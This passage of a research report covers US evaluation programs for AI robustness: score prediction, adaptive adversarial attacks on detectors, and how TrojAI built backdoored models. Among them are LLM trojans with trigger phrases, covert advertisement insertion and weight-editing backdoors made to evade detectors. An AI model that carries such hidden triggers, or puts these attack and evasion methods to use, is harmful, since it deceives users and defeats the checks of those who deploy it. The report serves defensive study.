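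Several papers acknowledge AIQ funding for at least one of their authors. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) is a theoretical study of how models learn a task from examples in a prompt. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) is about how performance improves with training time, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) is also about scaling. All three papers had other funders as well.

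Hayden Helm of the company Helivan, Carey Priebe of Johns Hopkins University and their collaborators have made the most direct attempt to predict scores. Their method uses the answers of models that other people have already tested. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar lists. Models with similar answers are then close together on a map of all the models. To predict a new model's score, the researchers ask it a few questions, place it on the map and look at the scores of the models nearest to it.

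Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, proved that with enough earlier models, this prediction is more accurate on average than the new model's score on the few questions alone. The proof has two main assumptions. Scores must change smoothly across the map, so that two models a distance *d* apart differ in score by at most γ*d* for some constant γ. The earlier models must also be varied enough that any new one will eventually have a close neighbor. If γ were 0.5 and the nearest neighbor were 0.1 away, the prediction would be off by at most 0.05, or five percentage points. But the theorem doesn't give the value of γ or the number of earlier models needed, so a user can't use it to guarantee the accuracy of a particular model's prediction.

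In the experiments, the method's average error after one mathematics question was 14.7 points, compared with 35.3 for the score on that question alone. After one legal reasoning question, the errors were 9.0 and 46.2. But guessing the average score of the earlier models, without using the new model's answer, gave an error of only 9.3, so the question added almost nothing. With 64 mathematics questions, the plain score was the better predictor, with an error of 3.9 points compared with the method's 7.0.

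That method works only if every model has answered the same questions, which is rare outside carefully managed leaderboards. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, removed this requirement with AIQ funding. They compare every answer from one model with every answer from the other, and weight each comparison by how similar the two questions are. An answer about fractions counts for a lot beside an answer about percentages, and for almost nothing beside a translation from German. In symbols, the similarity of models *i* and *j* is

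A = Σ k(q, q′) s(q, q′) / Σ k(q, q′),

where *q* runs over the questions that model *i* answered, *q′* runs over those that model *j* answered, *k* is the similarity of the two questions and *s* is the similarity of the two answers.

Helm and Ghosh's team proved two theorems. The first shows that the error in a model's estimated position on the map shrinks as 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of questions the model answers, even if no two models share a question. The error is larger when the models' questions have little in common. The second shows that, with enough earlier models, the new method does at least as well as the old one. It does strictly better when the models share no questions, as long as their answers carry some information about their scores.

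The researchers tested the method on two public collections of results. HELM-Lite has 93 models and 18 tasks, covering mathematics, translation, medicine and law. Every Eval Ever supplied 45 models and 16 tasks. For each prediction, they left out every other model from the same developer so that the prediction could not rely on a near-copy. The table shows the average error in percentage points. The blend is a weighted average of the plain score and the map's prediction.

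| Collection | Questions per task | Plain score | Map | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM-Lite | 1 | 29.2 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| HELM-Lite | 8 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| Every Eval Ever | 1 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Every Eval Ever | 8 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The experiments give a sense of how far off AIQ's target is, although they did not test it. Only the best result in the table has an average error as low as five points, and even then some predictions must miss by more than that.

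The method can also use a model's answers on other tasks to predict its score on a task it has never attempted. With ten models in the HELM-Lite data, the average error was 12.0 points, compared with 13.9 for a method that uses only the table of known scores. With all 93 models, the two methods were about equally accurate.

These savings are useful to anyone who has to test many models, but they do not solve the problem that led DARPA to set up the program, because the methods still predict scores on existing benchmarks. Helm and colleagues also created gaps by removing data at random, whereas real gaps depend on who developed a model, when it came out and how well people expected it to do.

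In a related paper, *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) tried to detect a hidden property of a model from its answers. They trained 100 variants of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on questions and answers from a public website. For half of the variants, the training data included material on politics and government, which stood in for sensitive data. They then used a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their answers. It performed best with questions about politics, but even with questions on unrelated topics it beat chance on average.

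The accompanying theorem limits the probability that the questions are useless, meaning that even the best classifier on the map would do no better than guessing. If the two groups differ in *r* ways, and a random question misses each with probability at most ρ, the probability that *m* questions are useless is at most *r*ρ^*m*, plus a term that vanishes as the number of labeled models grows. With *r* = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the first term is 33 percent after five questions and about 1 percent after twenty. The second term is harder to control, because for any fixed number of labeled models, there are cases in which the classifier will do little better than chance.

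### Are general guarantees possible?

That last limitation is an instance of a "no free lunch" theorem. Past results restrict future ones only if something connects the two, and there may be no connection that holds across everything people ask of a general-purpose model. A theory can assume a connection, as Helm and colleagues do in assuming that scores vary smoothly, but its guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

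Measuring a model from the outside can't guarantee that it behaves well on every input. For example, no feasible number of test questions could rule out the signature-based trojans that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

Looking inside the model has limited value because guarantees tend to weaken as models become larger and more flexible. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* certifies models after small adjustments that take few bits to describe. The method also applies in principle when developers retrain all the weights, but the description then becomes so long that the guarantee is generally useless at realistic sample sizes. Predictions based on scale are also disputed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) states the objection in its title, while *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is openly optimistic.

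AIQ's levels call for claims about stated problems and classes of problems, rather than a guarantee about everything. A proof that some capability can't be predicted from the available tests would also count as a result. The testing teams then check whether a theory's assumptions hold for real models. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) illustrate what a narrower guarantee might look like, although the work has no stated connection to AIQ. They retrain a model slightly to cancel the average shift that rewording causes inside it, and certify the result against random changes to the prompt.

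A guarantee about average performance can also hold for a model that contains a trojan. A trigger that appears in one input in a billion barely changes the model's average accuracy, so a 95 percent guarantee can still be true. This is reasonable protection for a user whose questions arrive by chance, but much weaker protection for an army, because its opponents will look for an input that fails and use it every time.

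University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project by Soheil Feizi, who helped develop the patch certificates, with Furong Huang and Andrew Wilson. The announcement does not name AIQ, but the project's aims overlap with the program's. The team plans to use a form of smoothing to keep language models' answers stable when users phrase a prompt differently. It also wants the models to withstand prompts that attackers write to get past the models' safeguards.

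## GARD: defenses tested against adaptive attack

GARD's proofs cover only small or narrowly defined changes to an input, so the program also had to test defenses by attacking them. Earlier tests of this kind had often missed weaknesses. A team would publish a new defense after a few well-known attacks failed against it, and other researchers would then break it with an attack designed for its weak point. In its 2019 call, DARPA complained that researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways with little relevance to security.

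A better test is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defense is final, by someone who knows how the defense works and is limited only by the threat model. The threat model sets out what the attacker knows and may change. For example, the attacker might know all the weights and be allowed to change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. If the designers then modify the defense, the attacker can build a new attack against the modified version.

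### The plan and the scores

DARPA planned GARD as a four-year program in three phases. Teams would first defend systems with one sensor, then systems with several sensors, such as two cameras, and finally systems that combine different kinds of data, such as video and sound. Some attackers would know almost nothing about the system, some could submit inputs and see the outputs, and some would have all the weights. Each phase had to include at least one test in the physical world.

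The main score, the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM), is the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers:

DFOM = (M − P)/(N − P).

N is the accuracy of an undefended system when nobody attacks it, P is its accuracy under attack, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90 to 10 percent and the defense raises it to 50, the DFOM is 40/80, or 0.5. DARPA's targets were 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. A second score, DIBD, replaces N with the accuracy under attack of a system that has an existing defense. A DIBD above 1 means the new defense is better than the existing one.

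These scores mean little if the attack is weak, and the call warned that a team could game a related measure by using a weak attack. It also barred the defense teams from inventing new attacks. GARD relied on published attacks, which the testers would adapt to each scenario and add to as more appeared. A defense could therefore pass every test and still fail against an attack published later.

### One evaluation, step by step

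In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) tested a GARD-funded defense for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They used 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They assumed an attacker who knows the weights and can set every pixel in one square patch to any value. In the test described here, the patch was 100 pixels wide and randomly placed.

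The team then trained the defense, which finds the patch and blacks it out before the image reaches the detector. They first trained a separate network on 55,000 attacked images to mark patch pixels. They then attacked the network itself and trained it on the resulting patches. Since an attacker might still hide part of a patch from the network, a final step covers every square that roughly matches the marked pixels. If the marking is accurate enough, this step provably covers the whole patch.

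The standard attack was projected gradient descent, which uses the detector's weights to find small changes that increase its error. The researchers ran this version for 200 steps on the patch's pixels, without adapting it to the defense.

For the adaptive version, the researchers attacked the detector and the defense together. One older defense in the comparison, JPEG compression, rounds off fine detail, which removes much of the attacker's pattern and leaves no useful gradient to follow. To get around this, the attacker runs the real compression to measure the detector's error, then calculates the next step as if compression had changed nothing. This works because a compressed picture is very similar to the original. Liu and colleagues used a similar method against the yes-or-no decisions in their own patch finder.

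They reported results on both clean and attacked images. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| Defense | Clean images | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
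| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

With these scores in place of accuracy, JPEG compression has a DFOM of 0.66 against the standard attack, close to DARPA's second-phase target, but only 0.10 against the adaptive attack, below even the first-phase target. Segment and Complete gets 0.88 against the standard attack and 0.86 against the adaptive one. Adversarial training, which trains the detector itself on attacked images, has no separate step for an attacker to work around, but it helps only slightly and lowers the score on clean images by almost nine points. With adversarial training as the existing defense, Segment and Complete has a DIBD of 7, more than twice the final target for images, mainly because adversarial training recovers so little.

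Most of the protection came from attacking the patch finder during training. The score under adaptive attack was 18.7 with neither this training nor the final covering step, 40.5 with the training alone, and 44.0 with both.

### Why one adaptive attack is not enough

A defense that survives an attack may still be weak, because the attacker may have missed the right approach. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them using only known techniques. Almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without thinking through how to change it for their own.

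One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network (a tenth of them in the version Tramèr and colleagues attacked) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs survive, so the network's error jumps abruptly, and the gradient at one point doesn't predict the error slightly farther away. The designers reported that the defense, combined with adversarial training, kept 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps.

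At each step of their attack, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image. This smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16 percent. They concluded that adding the defense had made adversarial training less effective.

Another of the 13 defenses was meant to detect adversarial examples, on the theory that they react unusually to added noise. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71 percent. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until the network's scores for each class matched those of a genuine image from a different class, and made sure the match held when noise was added. Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none.

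Segment and Complete also failed against an attack that its designers had not tried. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used an image generator to make patches that look like natural pictures. The defense may have failed because its patch finder was trained on patches that look like noise.

### The shared tools

In December 2021, DARPA released a set of testing tools to the public (DARPA, 2021). Armory, a testbed from the contractor Two Six Technologies, lets researchers run a defense against known attacks in a chosen scenario and lets others repeat the test. Many of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an IBM code library that began outside GARD and that the program expanded. The library covers deceptive inputs, data poisoning, and attempts to steal a model or its training data.

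Google Research contributed self-study material built around "test dummies", which are defenses its researchers know to be broken. Each uses a common idea, and the reader practices finding the flaw. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The Armory testbed can reliably rerun a list of attacks, but someone still has to work out how a new defense might fail, and the self-study material gives readers practice in doing that.

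Bruce Draper, the program manager by then, wanted the field to follow cryptography, where designers publish their methods and invite others to break them. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, he also said that one reason for making the tools free to everyone was that the military could not protect a city full of self-driving cars by securing its own systems, since most of the cars would belong to private owners.

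### APRICOT: patches in real photographs

The release also included APRICOT, a collection of photographs from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) designed 60 patches to make object detectors report things that were not there. They made one round and one square patch for each combination of ten objects, such as an apple or a person, and three detectors. They optimized each patch over many backgrounds, sizes and rotations to prepare it for real conditions.

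They printed the patches ten inches wide and gave them to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 phone pictures of them in public places. For comparison, they also pasted the patches into existing photographs. The table shows how often each detector reported an object at a patch designed for that detector.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
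|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The attacks were much less effective in real photographs, partly because the patches were smaller. Pasted patches filled 5 to 25 percent of the picture, while photographed ones usually filled about 2 percent. Among patches that filled less than 10 percent, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in 7 percent of the pasted cases and 15 percent of the photographs. But the rate at which it reported any object still fell from 80 percent for pasted patches to 41 percent in photographs, so size does not explain the whole difference. The "any object" rates may also overstate the attackers' skill, because detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and some plain colored cards might have had the same effect.

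Braunegg and colleagues then trained a network to find the patches, and it achieved an average precision of 94.3 out of 100. An identical network trained on squares and circles of random noise scored 93.6. The networks had apparently learned to spot bright, busy textures, and the team warned that an attacker could avoid detection by using more natural colors. *Diffusion to Confusion* later used natural-looking patches successfully against Segment and Complete.

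Liu and colleagues also tried their defense on APRICOT and cut the attack success rate from 7.97 to 2.17 percent. The test set had only 138 photographs, so the number of successful attacks fell from 11 to 3. The patches could not be adapted to the defense because MITRE had printed them before it existed.

### Are tiny pixel changes a realistic threat?

Much of this research assumes an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Critics object that this is unrealistic. Someone who can edit the pixels inside a camera system could do more damage in other ways, while someone outside it has to use a sticker or a sign, and printing and photography tend to destroy faint patterns.

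In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend the small-change test as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The test also gives researchers a common standard for comparing defenses. The argument is persuasive for defenses meant to stop every kind of attack, but weaker for specialized ones. Levine and Feizi's defense, for example, gives certified protection against patches but does poorly against faint changes to the whole image.

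GARD's move toward physical scenarios partly answered this objection, but its tests were not always physically realistic. In the seventh evaluation, the evaluators pasted patches into already rendered images of street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, rebuilt 20 such scenes so that the simulator rendered the patch as part of the scene, accounting for lighting and obstructions. Most of the team worked at Intel, which also built defenses for the program with Georgia Tech.

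The detector's average precision was 43.3 when the patch was an ordinary painting. An attacker who ignored how the simulator would draw the patch reduced this only to 38.7, even with no limit on the patch's colors. When the attacker used the simulator's output to guide each step, the score fell to zero. A patch that changed the painting by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice, still reduced it to 4.2. The same method defeats JPEG compression, with the compression step in place of the simulator.

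Xu and colleagues also tested it on printed images. They printed six images on an office laser printer, photographed the page with a phone and gave the pictures to a classifier, which got five right. An ordinary attack that changed pixel values by at most 4 steps made the classifier get all six digital images wrong, but the classifier got three right once they were printed and photographed. The team then used each photograph to plan the next change and printed the page again. After 12 rounds, the classifier got none right.

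These results show that printing and photography are not a reliable defense against faint changes. But the attacker had unusually good feedback and could redraw the exact scene or reprint the page after every step. Xu and colleagues left for future work the task of making patches that still work when the surroundings change, so the results do not show that someone could fool a passing car this way.

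*Talk Proposal* (2019), an early case for testing in CARLA, suggested that adding a depth sensor could make attacks harder because an attacker would have to change an object's shape as well as its colors. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2022) describes a tool for making such test data with simulated cameras, depth sensors, radar and LIDAR, which measures distance with laser light. DARPA's announcement of SABER, *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), acknowledged that most demonstrations of attacks on AI had still taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and have full access to the model.

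### Where robustness stands now

As GARD was winding down, DARPA official Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns. To be state of the art, a defense has to outperform other defenses, which is easier than meeting the program's original target of recovering 95 percent of lost accuracy.

Image classifiers are still vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6 percent of clean images and 75.3 percent of attacked ones when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. Since these attacks bring an undefended model's accuracy close to zero, the DFOM is roughly 0.76. On ImageNet, the 30 models average 73.1 percent on clean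 images and 46.7 percent under attack, even though the attacker can change each value by only 4 steps.

Robust models are also less accurate on clean images, a drawback that papers seldom report. Bunzel found that ordinary models of the same or a similar design scored higher on these images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The defended models may be less robust than their scores suggest, because the leaderboard uses a fixed set of four attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that methodological flaws still undermine many such tests, and it ranks attack programs by how well they expose a model's weaknesses. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) indicates another limit on what a high score means.

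Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Researchers can easily check whether a classifier misread a stop sign, but Rando and colleagues point out that a "harmful" answer has no formal definition. Evaluators often use another language model as the judge, and attackers may be able to fool that model too. Attacks also have no natural limit, since the attacker can write anything. Gradient methods work poorly on text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by tiny amounts, and people were still finding better attacks than automated methods could. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

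*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defenses, mostly from earlier research on other kinds of model, that adaptive attacks later broke. It suggests that outsiders probably won't check language-model defenses as thoroughly, because attacking such large models takes far more time and computing power. If so, weak defenses could go unchallenged for longer.

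Competitions in which people attack real models can make up for some of this. NIST favors them because real attackers keep tailoring their methods to particular defenses. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a test of 19 models with attacks from one such competition. Nearly all the models broke their rules, and larger or more capable ones were not much more robust.

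## How TrojAI built its test rounds, from image classifiers to language models

To score a trojan detector, evaluators must know which models contain trojans, and the surest way to know is to build the models. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI's test and evaluation team built 27 datasets containing 19,264 models, about half of which had trojans. The earliest models, from June 2020, were image classifiers that recognized five kinds of traffic sign. The largest, from 2024, were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

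### What a buyer can see

TrojAI's threat model assumes a buyer who receives a finished model and must decide whether to use it. The buyer has the weights and perhaps a few ordinary inputs, but not the training data or a reliable record of the training. Reese and colleagues explain that the program chose this situation because many organizations buy models from suppliers, download them from public repositories or adapt someone else's model to a new task. IARPA points out that a trojan may survive such an adaptation.

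Someone other than a model's supplier can also add a trojan. In one scenario the test team had in mind, an attacker downloads a popular model from the repository Hugging Face, trains it a little further to add a trojan, and uploads it under a similar name. Training a model in-house does not fully protect against trojans either, because much training data comes from the web. The images in large collections are sometimes spread over many websites, and Will Pearce pointed out at the Black Hat security conference in 2023 that an attacker could buy an expired domain name and replace the images stored there.

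TrojAI did little work on finding poisoned examples in training data, which the buyer in its scenario does not have. It excluded backdoors in a network's architecture, such as a tampered activation function, because a buyer can compare the design with the published one. All the trojans in its tests are in the values of the weights.

Because detectors could mistake ordinary errors for trojans, the team required high accuracy, over 99 percent in the first three image rounds. It set aside another 28,235 models, some as spares and others because they weren't accurate enough or their triggers didn't work reliably enough, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025). The tests therefore consist mostly of reliable trojans in models that otherwise perform well. A detector's score is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unreliable trojan or a mediocre model with no trojan.

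### How the blind tests worked

For most rounds, the team divided its models into three sets. It published the training set, with the right answer for each model, so that anyone could build a detector. It kept the test set secret and used it to score submissions for the leaderboard. It also kept back a holdout set to check whether detectors would score similarly on new models.

Performers packaged each detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and uploaded it to Google Drive. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each container to a virtual machine with no network connection, ran the detector on each secret model and posted the scores. The isolation protected NIST's computers from outsiders' code and kept detectors from fetching outside data. NIST also provided a small trial server for debugging.

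Teams outside the program could enter if they named a contact at their institution. Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped to involve more of the research community.

A team could submit roughly every twelve hours. By changing one setting at a time and keeping whatever improved the score, it could fit its detector to test models it had never seen. The holdout set was meant to expose this. After the first round, the test team used it to retest the five containers, from four teams, that had met the program's target of a log score below 0.3465 on the test set. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the test team's notice to participants, reports that three of the five met the target again. The other two scored about 0.40 and 0.41. They may have fitted the test set too closely or been lucky the first time, but the holdout set had only 100 models, so the margin of error on each score was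 about 0.1, too wide to tell which.

Containers in the official test also had to be able to retrain on a new set of similar models, so that the software would remain useful after the round. NIST's *Results* warns that the scores apply only to the dataset used and do not measure a detector's general quality.

The table groups the datasets by type of model. Two of them, both from 2024, tested trojan removal rather than detection.

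| Type of model | Dates | Datasets | Models | Models per training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 – June 2024 | 6 | 6,790 | 287–1,104 |
| Smaller text models | March 2021 – August 2023 | 6 | 6,882 | 48–1,656 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 – February 2023 | 2 | 918 | 121–144 |
| Cybersecurity models | December 2022 – December 2024 | 6 | 2,568 | 48–384 |
| Reinforcement learning agents | July 2023 – October 2024 | 4 | 1,912 | 48–238 |
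| Large language models | April – October 2024 | 3 | 194 | 2–12 |
| Total | | 27 | 19,264 | |

Large language models make up 1 percent of the models, though they take up a quarter of the 3.3 terabytes of weights. Most of what the program learned about detection therefore comes from much smaller models.

### Traffic signs, patches and filters

The first round used classifiers for five invented traffic signs. The team pasted pictures of the signs onto road scenes, varying the angle, size and weather. It planted a trojan in half of the classifiers. The trigger was a single-color polygon with 3 to 12 sides, placed somewhere on the sign.

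The team built an experiment into the dataset to learn what makes a trojan hard to find. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the team varied the network design, the size of the trigger (around 6 or 20 percent of the sign) and the share of poisoned images in the target class (around 10 or 50 percent). None of these three factors predicted how well the detectors did. A software bug caused six models with no trigger to be labeled as trojaned, including two of the 100 test models.

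In August 2020, the second round made the models more varied. Each recognized between 5 and 25 signs, and together they used more than 20 network designs. Some triggers affected one class of sign, some two, and others every class. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* also lists a new kind of trigger, an Instagram-style filter that changes the whole image, for example by giving it a sepia tone. A filter doesn't contain the compact, answer-changing patch that many detection methods look for.

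The third round, in December 2020, kept this design but added adversarial training, which was planned in the original call as a precaution against false positives. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the team used two training methods and attacks that changed pixel values by up to 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps out of 255. Either 10 or 30 percent of the training batches contained attacked images.

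Some of the image models had triggers that worked only under certain conditions. A class-conditional trigger, for example, affects only one kind of object. In an interview with AFCEA, a military communications association, the program manager described a yellow sticky note that makes a model read a stop sign as a yield sign but would probably do nothing on a yield sign. To get this effect, the test team also put the trigger on other signs during training and kept their correct labels, so the model learned to respond to the trigger only on the targeted kind of sign.

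Other triggers depended on position or color, so a patch might work only on the lower left of a sign, or only if it was red. A model could have up to four triggers, and some models could misclassify the same sign as either of two others, depending on which trigger appeared.

These conditions make the search much larger. If a trigger works on every class, a detector examining a 25-class model has 25 possible target classes to try. If the trigger works on only one class, the detector has 25 × 24 = 600 pairs of original and target class to try, and even the right patch may fail if tried in the wrong place.

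### Words as triggers

The program moved to text in early 2021. *Round5 is Now Live* (2021) announced the change and told participants that their existing containers would no longer run because the interface had changed. The models in this round did sentiment classification, judging whether a text was positive or negative. The team trained them on movie and product reviews, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. A trigger was now a word or short phrase inserted into the review.

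TrojAI added two more tasks that year. In named entity recognition, a model labels the names in a text, such as those of people and places. In extractive question answering, it answers a question by picking out words from a given passage. These tasks tested whether a detection method still worked when a model's output was not a single label for the whole input. The January 2022 round mixed all three tasks. Its official name, nlp-summary, is misleading because NIST describes no models that summarize text.

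The team used both strings of unrelated words and common idioms as triggers. A string of unrelated words is unlikely to turn up by accident, but someone reading the input would probably notice it. Ordinary users may type a common idiom and set off the trojan, though it is less noticeable as a trigger. The team did not try a textual equivalent of the image filter, such as a trigger that depends on the style of a whole document, so these rounds provide no evidence about whether detectors could find one.

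### Objects that disappear

The program added object detectors in 2022, which gave the attacker more ways to cause harm. A trojan could mislabel an object, delete the box around it, move the box or add a box around nothing. In one photograph of a herd of zebras, the model detected every animal except the one with the trigger patch on it.

A local trigger affected only the object it was on, while a global trigger could sit in the background and affect every object of a certain class. The team placed triggers in both synthetic scenes and real photographs, including one in the middle of a roundabout. They later gave the patches texture to make them harder to reconstruct.

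### Malware that passes as harmless

From December 2022, the team also tested models that do security work. The first of these rounds used classifiers that decide whether a PDF file is malicious. The classifiers work from 135 numbers that describe the file, such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects, rather than from the file itself.

To plant a trojan, the team identified the features that most influenced a clean model's decisions. It then set 3 to 30 of these features to a particular combination of values in some of the harmless training files, without changing the files' labels, which were still correct. The model learned to treat the combination as a sign of a harmless file, and an attacker could then give a malicious file the same values.

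This works only if a real file can have those values. The team used a software tool to find and discard altered sets of numbers that could not correspond to a valid PDF. For Android apps, it changed only entries in the manifest, where an app lists the hardware and permissions it needs. The team also tried existing detection methods in advance to make the round difficult. The best method had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one of the poisoning methods.

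Another round used models that detect traffic between hacked computers and the people controlling them. These models treated the first 784 bytes of a network session as a 28-by-28 grayscale image, with one pixel per byte. The team confined the trigger to the content of the packets so that the headers, which direct the traffic, stayed valid. A month later, in March 2024, the team repeated the round with random network addresses in the data to stop the models from relying on particular addresses.

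In August 2024, the models had to identify packers, tools that compress or disguise a program. The trigger was an extra section of arbitrary bytes in a Windows program, which made the model more likely to identify the packer as UPX.

### Agents that walk into lava

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An attacker can therefore plant a trojan by changing the rewards. Earlier researchers had done this with agents that play Atari games, using a gray square in the corner of the screen as the trigger. That was very similar to TrojAI's image trojans, so the team looked for something different.

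In TrojAI's first round for agents, in July 2023, the agent had to cross a small grid without stepping into a line of lava. It saw only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it, encoded as small whole numbers. If it reached the goal after *t* of the *T* steps allowed, its reward was 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*, so an agent that took half the permitted steps earned 0.55. The trigger multiplied all the numbers in the agent's view by one constant and added another. When the trigger appeared during training, the agent earned its reward for entering the lava instead of reaching the goal.

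An attacker could rarely use such a trigger, because it requires changing the signal between the agent's sensors and its network. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) had proposed triggers made of things that can occur naturally in the agent's surroundings. The next round, in August 2023, used a trigger of this kind. The lava squares were now placed at random, and the trigger was a cross of five of them. Once the agent had seen a cross, it earned a reward only for stepping into one of those five squares. Crosses rarely form by chance, so the team added training scenes in which one always appeared.

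Two later rounds made the agents more complex. In the September 2024 round, the agent saw an object in a room, walked down a corridor and had to turn toward the matching object at the end. It could not see both places at once, so it needed a network with memory. The trigger was a pattern of colors on the walls, which made the agent turn the wrong way. The pattern was out of sight by the time the agent reached an object, so the agent had to remember the pattern too. The team thought networks with memory might be harder to check.

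In October 2024, the agent was a simulated wheeled robot that drove to a target and avoided an obstacle while other objects wandered around it. If these objects flanked or followed the robot, they triggered the trojan, and the robot headed for the obstacle. An attacker could set off a trojan like this without touching the robot or its software.

### Language models and the phrase that gave itself away

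Meta's release of its open-weight LLaMA models in 2023 made it practical for TrojAI to study large language models. The April 2024 round used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. The test set had 12 models, half of them trojaned, and detectors had 30 minutes of computing time per model, according to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*.

These simple trojans made the model produce a fixed reply when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". This phrase was rare in the model's earlier training but appeared many times in the training that planted the trojan, so the model learned the trigger itself as well as the reply. Given only the word "mercury", it went on to write "laboratory thermometer".

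This made the trojan very easy to detect. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary model might give "laboratory" a probability of one in 10,000 after "mercury", while the trojaned model gives it nearly 1. A detector could start with single words and look for continuations with unusually high probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, it would have to try only 32,000 first words, not the roughly 33 trillion possible three-word phrases, which are too many to search.

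For its later language models, the team wanted a trojan that changed the meaning of an answer rather than producing fixed words. It had a Llama model write altered versions of the answers in a public collection of instructions and answers. In one case, the trojaned model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for a made-up product related to the question. In testing, the trained models wrote advertisements that were not in the training data, often suited to the question.

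A detector could no longer look for one fixed reply, but the trigger was still an exact word or phrase. Reese and colleagues describe research that went further by editing a model's weights directly. It treats part of the network as a lookup table, in which the subject of a sentence is the key and a fact about it is the stored value. An attacker can change what the model returns for a chosen key without retraining the model. One such method, BadEdit, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its triggers often had success rates near 100%. Later researchers used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the key. Any text on that topic could then set off the trojan, which left no fixed phrase for a detector to recover.

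### Why a shared starting point helps the detector

The team could train a network from random weights or fine-tune an existing one by training it a little further. Fine-tuning made trojans much easier to detect for methods that look for signs of them in the weights.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model. Ten clean fine-tuned versions might have values between 0.49 and 0.51, while a trojaned version has 0.56. Subtracting the original from each version makes the trojaned one stand out. Networks trained from scratch have no shared original to subtract, and each reaches a different solution. In ten such networks, the same weight could be anywhere between −1 and 1, so a value of 0.56 would not stand out.

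The advantage did not extend to trigger inversion, in which the detector searches for an input that acts as a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that this method worked better on models trained from scratch.

The team trained models from scratch wherever it could, because it considered this both harder and more realistic. The claim of realism is debatable. In the team's own Hugging Face scenario, the attacker fine-tunes a public model, so a careful buyer could download the original and compare the two. Training from scratch better matches a supplier that builds its own model and shares only the finished version. The team lacked the resources to train even the smaller large language models from scratch, so it started from public ones. The object detection rounds also started from public models.

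### Fewer examples to learn from

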